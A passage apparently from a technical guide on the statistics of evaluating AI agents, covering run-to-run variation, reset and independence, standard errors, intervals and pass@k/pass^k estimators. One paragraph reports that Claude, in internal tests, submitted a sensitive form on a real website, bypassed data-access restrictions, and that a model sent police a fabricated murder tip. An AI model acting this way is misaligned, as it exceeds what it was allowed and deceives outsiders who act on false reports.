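Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the observed variation between runs. Compared with each model's usual temperature, the standard deviation of the ten scores rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs, so the increases may be due to chance.

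In one case, the lower temperature also made the agent much worse. The model DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal scaffold, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 hoping for repeatable results may therefore measure a different agent from the one customers will use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses temperature 1.0, the default for most providers, for this reason.

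Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. The median point was within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, so the lower temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it.

One of their examples is a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to change a class called Paginator, which divides long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. They diverged at the 94th, where one wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax.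 The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

A single pair of runs can't show that the choice of a verb decided the outcome, because the runs could have differed again at any later token. An early split also doesn't always change the verdict. Claude Opus 5, for instance, completed 241 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 attempts, although its runs surely differed in wording. The coding experiment measured only S, so it doesn't show how much G or the product varies between runs.

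### Tools and starting states

Tools also add variation. A search may return its results in a different order, or a slow connection may make a tool call fail. *EnvPilot* (2026) reports three trials of its agent, EnvPilot, which installs the software a programming project needs. All three trials used temperature 0 and the same 112 projects, and the agent succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of them. The paper lists network delays, varying responses from outside services and small changes in the model's output as possible causes, but we can't tell from the three totals how much each contributed.

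*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses ten simulated tools, including ones for email, calendars and weather, that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining difference between runs must come from the model. This is a good way to study the model, but q then describes a world where tools never time out. For a release decision, it seems better to include tool faults about as often as they occur in practice, and a simulator can generate them from a seed.

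The starting state is the easiest source of randomness to control. In Thinkingbox, every run of a task begins with the same database records. Other simulations use a seed to vary the start, for example by choosing which customer calls and what is in stock. In that case q_i averages over both the starting states and the agent's behaviour, and the evaluator should say which starting states the seeds can produce.

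### The simulated user

For tasks that involve a conversation, Li and colleagues use a second model, GPT-5.4-mini at temperature 0.3, to play the customer. The customer's opening request is the same in every run, and the model writes the later replies using a list of facts that it may reveal if the agent asks. Its wording changes from run to run, so the pass rates average over different conversations. But they cover only one kind of customer, because the model is instructed to stay cooperative and never change its goal.

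The instructions also forbid the simulated user to invent facts, and Li and colleagues checked whether it complied. They took 15,000 archived conversations with 15 agents. In 9,157 of these, the simulated user had written at least one follow-up message, and there were 19,390 such messages in total. Two language models labelled each message as grounded or ungrounded and debated the cases on which they disagreed. A message was ungrounded if it contradicted the available facts or made an unsupported claim that could affect the task, such as an invented order number. Of the 9,157 conversations, 895 (9.77%) contained at least one message labelled ungrounded.

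The automatic method labelled 6.33% of the simulated user's messages ungrounded, but the true figure is probably lower. Two people independently reviewed 60 of those messages, and one confirmed 32 of the labels while the other confirmed 30. Both agreed with all 60 of the grounded labels they checked. If about half of the ungrounded labels are right, the simulated user went wrong in roughly 3% of its messages.

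The share of messages labelled ungrounded ranged from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% with GPT-5.2, so even an error rate of 3% could distort a comparison between agents. People did not check the labels for each agent separately, so part of this range could come from the labelling. If the difference is real, the simulated user invents answers more often with some agents, perhaps because of the questions those agents ask. Such an agent could fail tasks, or appear to break a rule, because it acted on a false order number that no real customer would have given. More runs would not remove this error, because it would recur at the same rate.

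### What independence requires

The standard error formula in the first section assumes that repeated runs of one agent on one task are independent. This means that every run has the same probability q_i of safe success, and that the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Two agents' results on the same task are still related, since a hard task is hard for both.

In practice, keeping runs independent means doing a full reset before each run, sharing no state or cache between runs, and using the same model version throughout. Li and colleagues give each attempt its own copy of the tools and the database, and they admit a task to the benchmark only after checking that it returns to the same starting state. They warn that attempts must not share "database rows, cached tool state, or side effects".

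If the shop testing the refund agent forgets to reset its test database, the customer will already have her money when the second run starts. The agent might then be marked successful for doing nothing, or it might pay her twice. Notes that the agent saved in an earlier run could also help it in a later one. A cache between the scaffold and the model could be worse, because if it stores the model's first reply and returns it whenever the same request comes in, all ten runs will start identically and may stay identical to the end.

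Faults like these can bias the average. They can also make it less precise than it looks. If any two runs of a task have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the variance of the average over n runs is

$$\frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor in brackets is 2.8, so the ten runs provide less information than four independent runs would. With a correlation of 1, they provide only as much information as a single run.

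If the model version changes partway through the runs, the average describes a mixture of two agents, possibly neither of which the developer will release. *Belief-State Engine* fixes the version wherever the provider offers a numbered one, and runs the methods it compares on the same day. Running them on the same day makes a silent update between the two methods less likely, though it can't rule one out.

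Live websites can't meet these conditions, because nobody can reset them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. On the day the report was published, Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a fabricated tip about an unsolved killing during a test on randomly selected websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

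Restoring a database would not have withdrawn the tip, so a second run would have started with a false report already in the police's records, and perhaps with a site that had begun to block the agent. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A simulated copy of a website is less realistic, but it protects outsiders and can be reset.

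### Crashes and timeouts

Some runs end because a server returns an error or a tool stops responding. Leaving these runs out, like leaving out attempts that run out of steps, can make the agent look better than it is if crashes are more common on hard tasks. They may well be, since hard tasks tend to take more steps and a crash can happen at any step.

Li and colleagues count every crashed run as a failure. Their software repeats a request up to five times if the server reports a temporary fault. This is reasonable because the run continues from where it was, and a released agent would normally do the same. But restarting the whole run until it finishes would remove the crashes from the data.

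Counting all crashes as failures can understate the agent's success rate, because some crashes are caused by test equipment that customers will never encounter. A sensible rule is to score a run as S = 0 if the same crash could happen after release, and to replace it only if the test equipment was at fault. The evaluator should write this rule down before seeing any verdicts and publish the number of replacements. The choice will often hardly matter. In the audit of the simulated user, 63 of the 9,157 conversations (0.7%) ended in a technical error.

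A crash can also destroy part of the record, so no one knows whether the agent had already broken a rule. This affects the safety rate g but not the safe success rate, because a run with S = 0 has Y = 0 whatever G was. A report should include the number of runs with unknown G.

### Sharing seeds between two versions

A developer comparing an old version of an agent with a new one can start both from the same environment seeds. Suppose the seed decides which customer calls. Half the customers are easy, and either version succeeds safely with 90% of them. The other half are hard, and either version succeeds safely with 30% of them. Each version then has q = 0.6. If the versions get separate customers, one may look better just because it got more easy ones. Giving both the same customers removes this source of error.

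The gain follows from the variance of a difference. With Y_A and Y_B for the outcomes of the two versions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_A-Y_B)=\mathrm{Var}(Y_A)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A,Y_B).$$

Each variance here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With separate customers, the covariance is 0 and the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. With shared customers, the covariance is 0.09, which is the variance of the rates 0.9 and 0.3 around their average, so the variance of the difference falls to 0.48 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.30. The developer therefore needs only about five-eighths as many runs with shared customers for the same precision.

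Sharing a seed between two versions helps only if the seed changes something that makes the task easier or harder for both. In Thinkingbox, the starting state is always the same, so a shared seed would have no effect on it. Sharing the seed for token sampling also helps little. The two versions assign different probabilities to the next token, so their texts soon diverge, and after that the same random numbers are applied to unrelated choices. A simulation can have this problem too if it draws random numbers in response to the agent's actions. Its designers can avoid this by randomly setting the important events, such as when an item goes out of stock, before the run begins.

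Pairing runs doesn't remove the need to repeat them. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compares two modes of several bug-fixing agents, and its main experiment runs each mode once on every bug. The paper notes that its paired test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. It therefore runs both modes of every agent two more times with one of its two models.

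A small, fixed set of seeds can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose the developer always tests on the same five customers, drawn at random from the population above. The chance that at least four of them are of the same kind is 37.5%. If four are easy, the average will settle at 0.78 however many times the agent serves them, and if four are hard it will settle at 0.42, while the true value is 0.6. As with any fixed set of tasks, the result describes only those five customers, which is enough for a regression suite. But a developer who keeps adjusting the agent until it does well on them may not improve it for anyone else. To estimate q over all customers, it is better to draw new seeds for each comparison and give the same new seeds to both versions.

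## Averaging the runs and measuring the error of the average

The estimated safe success rate from n independent runs on each of M tasks is the share of all runs that were both successful and safe. Calculating its margin of error takes more care, because repeating one task provides a lot of information about that task but very little about the others.

### The estimator and its variance

Let Y_ij be 1 if run j on task i succeeded safely, and 0 otherwise. The estimator averages over the runs on each task and then over the tasks:

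$$\hat q_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}Y_{ij},\qquad \hat q=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat q_i .$$

The estimate q̂ is unbiased for any n, even with one run per task, provided the grader's verdicts are right. Each Y_ij has expectation q_i, so each task average does too, and the expectation of q̂ is the average of the q_i. For a fixed set of tasks, that average is q. If the tasks are a random sample, the average of the q_i varies from sample to sample, but its expectation is the population rate, so q̂ is still unbiased.

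Extra runs make the estimate more precise. As with the coin, the average of n independent runs on task i has variance q_i(1 − q_i)/n, and averaging over M tasks divides this by M again. For a fixed set of tasks,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{W}{Mn},\qquad W=\mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)],$$

where the expectation is the average over tasks. W is the within-task variance. It is 0 if the agent always passes or always fails each task, and largest if every task is a coin toss.

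If the tasks are a sample, the variance also includes the luck of which tasks the evaluator drew. Write B for the between-task variance, Var(q_i). Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{B}{M}+\frac{W}{Mn}.$$

More runs reduce only the term that contains n. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls that term prediction noise and the other data noise.

B and W are linked. By definition, B = E[q_i²] − q² and W = q − E[q_i²], so adding them gives

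$$B+W=q-q^2=q(1-q).$$

For a given safe success rate, the total variance is therefore fixed, and only how it divides within and between tasks can change. In a NIST example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On questions about small tables of data, the models were more consistent on each question but their accuracy varied more between questions than it did on questions about whether logical arguments are valid.

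The same identity shows why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. The average stays at 0.5 and W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. More runs could have reduced the noise from W, but they can't reduce the noise from B. Wang observed something similar when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

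### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, of which 75 are easy and 25 are hard. It succeeds safely with probability 0.9 on an easy task and 0.1 on a hard one. The average over all tasks is then q = 0.70. The within-task variance is 0.09, because 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 are both 0.09. The between-task variance is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12. The two variances add up to 0.21, which equals q(1 − q) = 0.7 × 0.3.

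The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs per task | Fixed tasks | Sampled tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.5 |

The last entry reflects chance variation in which tasks are sampled. If three-quarters of all tasks are easy, a random sample of 100 typically contains about four more or four fewer than 75 easy tasks. Each hard task that replaces an easy one lowers the average by 0.8 points, so the estimate is typically off by about 3.5 points even if the evaluator measures every task perfectly.

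With five runs per task there are 500 outcomes, and the standard error of their average is 1.3 points for fixed tasks and 3.7 points for sampled tasks. Applying the coin formula to all 500 outcomes gives √(0.21/500), or 2.05 points, which is too large for fixed tasks and too small for sampled tasks. A 95% interval calculated from 2.05 points would contain the population rate only about 72% of the time.

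Miller warns against this pooled formula, but *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for an agent's overall accuracy. Later, the same paper gives the correct two-part variance.

Evaluators also disagree about which of the two correct figures to publish. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because its published intervals cover only the variation between runs. He thinks intervals should also account for the choice of tasks, unless those particular tasks are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions. His criticism seems right for a public comparison of agents, since few readers care about the exact tasks in the set.

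### Calculating the standard error from results

In practice nobody knows the q_i, so the evaluator has to estimate both variances from the runs. For fixed tasks, q̂_i(1 − q̂_i) comes out slightly too small on average, and multiplying it by n/(n − 1) corrects this. The standard error is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\hat q_i(1-\hat q_i)}{n-1}}.$$

Splitting the variance requires at least two runs per task. With one run, the evaluator can estimate only the total, q(1 − q). Using the total for a fixed set of tasks gives an interval that is too wide, 4.6 points instead of 3.0 in the example. NIST also found that the simple formula gave much wider intervals than necessary for the fixed questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

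Another common method is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the scores. This estimates the right quantity but ignores most of the information in the question-level results. Wang simulates 100 questions with five answers each, where every answer is a coin toss. The variance estimate calculated from the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the estimate calculated question by question. The five scores contain only four independent pieces of information about the noise, while the question-level results contain 400.

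For sampled tasks the calculation is simpler. The observed task averages vary both because the tasks differ and because each average rests on only n runs, so their variance already estimates B + W/n. Dividing it by M gives the whole squared standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{sampled}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat q_i-\hat q)^2}.$$

Adding a separate term for the runs would count that noise twice.

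Miller arrives at practically the same figure with *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences for observations that come in related groups. Here each task is a cluster and its n runs are the members. Written for equal numbers of runs, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{Mn}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}(Y_{ij}-\hat q)(Y_{il}-\hat q)}.$$

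The terms with j = l give the pooled figure, and the rest account for the tendency of runs on the same task to have similar results. For task i, the double sum equals n²(q̂_i − q̂)², so the formula depends only on the task averages. It then differs from the previous formula only in dividing by M² instead of M(M − 1), which matters little unless there are few tasks.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he clustered the questions by passage instead of treating them as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51.

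Tasks can form clusters too. An evaluator who wants to generalise from the aircraft-emergency benchmark to new scenarios should treat each scenario as one cluster containing all its tasks and runs, which leaves only 12 independent units.

The *bootstrap* estimates the same error by simulation. The evaluator draws M tasks at random from the M tested, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. All the runs of each drawn task are included. The evaluator computes the average, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Li and colleagues use this method for the 507 business tasks in Thinkingbox, and for GPT-5.4 it gives a range of 62.2% to 68.5% around a pass rate of 65.4%. The evaluator has to draw whole tasks, because drawing individual runs from the pool only reproduces the pooled error. Miller considers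 the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the share of successes that were unsafe.

To compare two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator takes the difference between their averages on each task and applies the formula for sampled tasks to those differences. Much of the between-task variance then cancels, as it did for the two versions that served the same customers. The remaining variance is often mostly run-to-run noise, which more runs can reduce. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them. With one answer per problem and no pairing by problem, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2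 and 4. Wang's data cover only correctness, so it is unclear whether safety verdicts, or the product of success and safety, behave the same way.

### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\rho=\frac{B}{B+W}.$$

In the example, this ratio is 0.12/0.21, or 0.57. It is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly drawn task. The runs are independent once we know the task, but if we don't, a safe success on the first run suggests that the task is easy, which makes a safe success on the second more likely.

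For sampled tasks, the variance is the pooled variance multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same factor that applies when a faulty reset links the runs. With five runs per task and ρ = 0.57, the factor is about 3.3, so the 500 runs estimate the population rate about as precisely as 152 runs on 152 different tasks would.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation for agents that answer questions using web search, mostly with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o was correct in 6.6% of attempts, with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 in 44.2%, with a correlation of 0.63.

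They interpret a higher correlation as greater consistency, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. This advice is doubtful, because a less consistent agent can have a higher correlation. Since the total variance is q(1 − q), their figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore less consistent on a typical question, even though its correlation was twice as high. GPT-4o's consistent answers were mostly wrong. The correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time has a correlation of 0, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. The standard error of the difference between two agents is a better guide to whether a gain is real.

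In Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar pass rates, 58.3% and 57.4%, but the intervals that Li and colleagues publish imply a correlation between runs on the same task of about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and just under 0.5 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra had the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did on only 99. GPT-6 Astra's standard error is larger than Kimi-K3's if the tasks are treated as a sample (2.0 points against 1.6), but smaller if they are treated as fixed (about 0.2 points against 0.4).

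Published correlations aren't always comparable, because studies group runs differently. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that operated specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies. It tried 432 configurations on each task, varying the language model, the time limit and the instructions, and ran each configuration five times. The correlation between runs of the same configuration was 0.46 among runs that made a genuine attempt and 0.39 among all runs that finished. These figures measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the configuration, so they aren't comparable with figures for how much comes from the task. More than half of the variation was between runs of the same configuration. The figures also exclude unfinished runs, although 42% of the configurations finished in some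 runs and not in others. Scoring unfinished runs as failures could change the correlation considerably.

### Choosing an interval

The usual 95% interval is q̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the *central limit theorem*, which implies that an average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. For the 100 tasks with five runs each, the interval is 67.4% to 72.6% if the tasks are fixed and 62.7% to 77.3% if they are a sample.

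With few outcomes, or an average near 0 or 1, the approximation breaks down. If the refund agent succeeds safely in all ten of its runs, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, as if failure were impossible. With nine of ten, the interval extends to 1.09, which no probability can reach. The main alternatives for a single proportion avoid both problems:

- The *Wilson* interval contains every value of q for which the observed average would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that value of q and not from the observed average.
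- The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses exact probabilities. It leaves out a value of q only if a result at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%.
- A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about q before the runs. If the prior is uniform, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then after c safe successes in n runs the belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c. The interval is its middle 95%.

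Here are the results for two possible outcomes on the refund task:

| Interval | 6 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.30 to 0.90 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 1 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.998 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations. They drew true success rates at random, simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions from each, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap interval also contained the true rate less often than its stated level. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than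 necessary. For a single proportion, Wilson or Bayesian therefore seems better, and Clopper–Pearson suits an evaluator who needs a guarantee that the interval will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

All three alternatives assume independent outcomes with the same probability. They suit repeated runs on one task, or one run on each of many sampled tasks. Entering 350 successes out of 500 runs on 100 tasks into any of them repeats the mistake of the pooled formula. Chandrahas (2026) states this limitation in *evalci*, a software library for such calculations, and offers a bootstrap over whole clusters for repeated runs.

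When there are several runs per task but only a small sample of tasks, clustered standard errors account for the grouping. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them are also too narrow when data are scarce. If every run on every task passes, the task averages don't vary, so the standard error is 0 and the interval has zero width, however few tasks there were. The safety rate has the same problem when no run contains a violation.

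Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model with two unknowns, the overall rate θ and a number d that describes how alike the tasks are. Each task's rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1). To fit the model, the evaluator draws many pairs of θ and d from a prior, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ as the interval. In their simulations of clustered data, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size.

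The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the data came from the same model and priors that the method assumes. With data that did not match the priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true value at least as often as the normal ones. With a few hundred tasks or more and an average well away from 0 and 1, the methods give similar answers, and the normal interval with a clustered standard error is adequate.

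Stronger assumptions can also make intervals narrower. NIST fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which assumes that question difficulty follows a particular distribution. The model's intervals for performance on the wider population of questions were narrower than those from task averages. The added precision is real if the assumption holds, which the evaluator can partly check against the data.

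### Priors and rankings in "Don't Pass@k"

A uniform prior has a different effect when the evaluator gives one to every task separately. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use such priors to rank language models on competition mathematics. After c_i successes in n runs, the posterior mean for task i, which is the average of the updated belief, is (1 + c_i)/(n + 2). Averaging over tasks gives

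$$\mu=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1+c_i}{n+2}=\frac{1+n\hat q}{n+2}.$$

For a given n, μ increases linearly with q̂. So if every model has the same number of runs per task, the posterior mean and the plain average always rank the models in the same order.

The values themselves can still be far apart. Each prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure on its task. In the 100-task example with five runs, that adds 200 imaginary runs to 500 real ones and pulls an observed 0.70 down to 0.643. The 95% interval from the method's formula would be roughly 0.615 to 0.671, which excludes the true rate of 0.70. Under the prior, very easy and very hard tasks are less common than they are here, and this small error accumulates over 100 tasks. A single uniform prior on the overall rate would barely move the estimate. The method is therefore safe for ranking models with equal n, but risky for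 deciding whether an agent reaches a fixed threshold. With unequal n, even the ranking can change. An agent that scores 0.70 over five runs per task gets a posterior mean of 0.643, below the 0.664 of an agent that scores 0.68 over twenty.

Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models on four sets of competition problems, with 80 trials per problem, to study how soon a ranking becomes stable. They used the ranking by average score over all 80 trials as the reference. They then resampled the trials to estimate how many it takes before the ranking matches the reference and stays that way. On HMMT 2025, ranking by the average took a mean of 44.2 trials, and ranking by the best of the pass@k scores took 69.5. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not settle within 80 trials by either method.

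The comparison favors the average over pass@k because it uses the average's own final ranking as the reference. Pass@k measures something else, so it could settle on a different order without being unstable. The more useful result is that even the plain average needs many trials to rank two close models reliably. In a simulation with 30 problems, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per problem, the average put them in the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199 trials per problem.

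Hariri and colleagues therefore suggest giving neighbouring models the same rank when the difference between them is within the noise. With 20 models and 80 trials per problem, this leaves 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and 13 or 14 on the other sets. Their noise estimate treats the problems as fixed, so some of the remaining differences might disappear or reverse with different problems of the same kind.

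## Computing pass@k and pass^k from the same runs

The safe success rate describes a single attempt at a task, but evaluators often want to know about several. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k independent runs on a task passes, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k pass. Both are averaged over tasks. Here a run passes if Y = 1.

### Two functions of the per-task rates

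If an agent passes task i with probability q_i, the chance that none of k independent runs passes is (1 − q_i)^k, and the chance that all of them pass is q_i^k. Averaging over the M tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[1-(1-q_i)^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}q_i^{\,k}.$$

At k = 1 both equal q. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always or never passes each task.

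Pass^k multiplies the Y values of k runs, and each Y is the product of S and G. Runs on the same task are independent, so the expected value of the product across runs is q_i^k. S and G in the same run are usually not independent, so E[SG] usually doesn't equal E[S]E[G]. If the refund agent's observed rates were its true ones, it would pass five runs in a row with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. Multiplying its separate success and safety rates first would give 0.56⁵ = 0.055, which is wrong because 0.56 treats success and safety in the same run as independent.

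The power also has to come before the average over tasks. Take the earlier example of 75 easy tasks with a rate of 0.9 and 25 hard ones with a rate of 0.1, so that q = 0.7. Pass^5 is 0.75 × 0.9⁵ + 0.25 × 0.1⁵ = 0.44, far above 0.7⁵ = 0.17. Pass@5 is 0.85, well below 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998. Differences between tasks raise pass^k because the easy tasks keep passing, and they lower pass@k because the hard tasks keep failing. For k = 2 the effect is exactly the between-task variance B:

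$$\text{pass}^2=q^2+B,\qquad \text{pass@}2=1-(1-q)^2-B.$$

The figure of 0.17 is the chance that the agent serves five customers safely and successfully when each brings a randomly drawn request. Pass^5 is the chance that it does so when all five bring the same request. A pass^5 of 0.44 is therefore not the chance that a shop with a mixture of requests gets through five customers without a mistake.

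Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request properly every time, however the customer words it. Their best agent, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If its success rate had been the same on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Its success rate must therefore have varied a lot between tasks, and it must have solved some of them nearly every time. These figures use τ-bench's reward, which misses some policy breaches, so a pass^8 that also required safety could not be higher.

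### Counting groups of runs

Splitting ten runs into two groups of five and checking whether every run in each group passed is a simple way to estimate pass^5, but it wastes most of the data because it ignores the other ways of choosing five runs from ten.

It is better to use every possible group. Let c be the number of the n runs on a task that were both successful and safe, and let $\binom{n}{k}$ be the number of different groups of k runs among the n. In $\binom{c}{k}$ of those groups every run passed, and in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them none did. A binomial coefficient is 0 when the lower number is larger than the upper one. The estimates for the task are then

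$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark score is their average over tasks.

Both estimates are unbiased. Any group of k runs is k independent attempts, so all k pass with probability q_i^k. The pass^k estimate is the share of groups in which all k runs passed, so its expected value is also q_i^k, even though the groups overlap. The argument for pass@k is the same, but counts groups in which at least one run passed. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove it this way in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*.

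Chen and colleagues published the pass@k formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) as a less noisy alternative to generating k programs and checking whether any worked. Yao and colleagues published the pass^k formula in 2024.

The refund agent has n = 10 and c = 6. For k = 5 there are 252 groups, and 6 of them contain only passing runs, so the estimate of pass^5 is 6/252 = 0.024. The estimate of pass@5 is 1, because only four runs didn't pass and any group of five must include one that did. The table compares these estimates with the *plug-in* estimate of pass^k, (c/n)^k, which uses the observed rate c/n in the definition.

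| k | pass@k, unbiased | pass^k, unbiased | pass^k, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.167 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.028 |

The estimate depends on what c counts. The agent reached the goal in 8 of its 10 runs, and setting c = 8 gives a pass^5 of 56/252 = 0.222. That is about nine times the joint figure, although only two more runs count as passes.

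The formulas need n to be at least k, and no other unbiased estimator can use fewer runs. The expected value of anything computed from n runs is a polynomial in q_i of degree at most n, so it can't match q_i^k, which has degree k, when n is less than k. Walder and Karkhanis make this argument for pass@k, using a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950, and it applies equally to pass^k. Ten runs per task therefore can't provide an unbiased estimate of pass^20. The plug-in formula still gives an estimate, but that estimate is 1 for any agent that passed all ten runs.

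### Bias and variance

The unbiased estimate of pass^5 is right on average over all the results the agent might have produced, though it can look wrong for a single result. If q_i is 0.6, the true pass^5 is 0.078. After six passes in ten runs, the plug-in estimate matches this exactly, while the unbiased estimate is only 0.024. But the agent will sometimes pass 8 of its 10 runs, or all 10, and the plug-in estimate is too high after these lucky results by more than it is too low after unlucky ones. It averages 0.133, which is 70% too high. The unbiased estimate averages 0.078, because it gives 0.024 for six passes but 0.222 for eight and 1 for ten.

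The plug-in estimate of pass^k is never too low on average, because x^k curves upwards. For k = 2, its bias is q_i(1 − q_i)/n, the variance of the observed pass rate. The bias is zero for tasks that the agent always or never passes and largest for those in between, so the estimate overstates pass^k more for inconsistent agents than for consistent ones.

The exact variance of the unbiased estimate follows from listing the possible values of c. With h(c) for the estimate when c runs pass,

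$$\mathrm{Var}=\sum_{c=k}^{n}h(c)^2\binom{n}{c}q_i^{\,c}(1-q_i)^{n-c}-q_i^{\,2k}.$$

For large n there are simpler approximations:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\text{pass@}k}\bigr)\approx\frac{k^2q_i(1-q_i)^{2k-1}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\text{pass}^k}\bigr)\approx\frac{k^2q_i^{\,2k-1}(1-q_i)}{n}.$$

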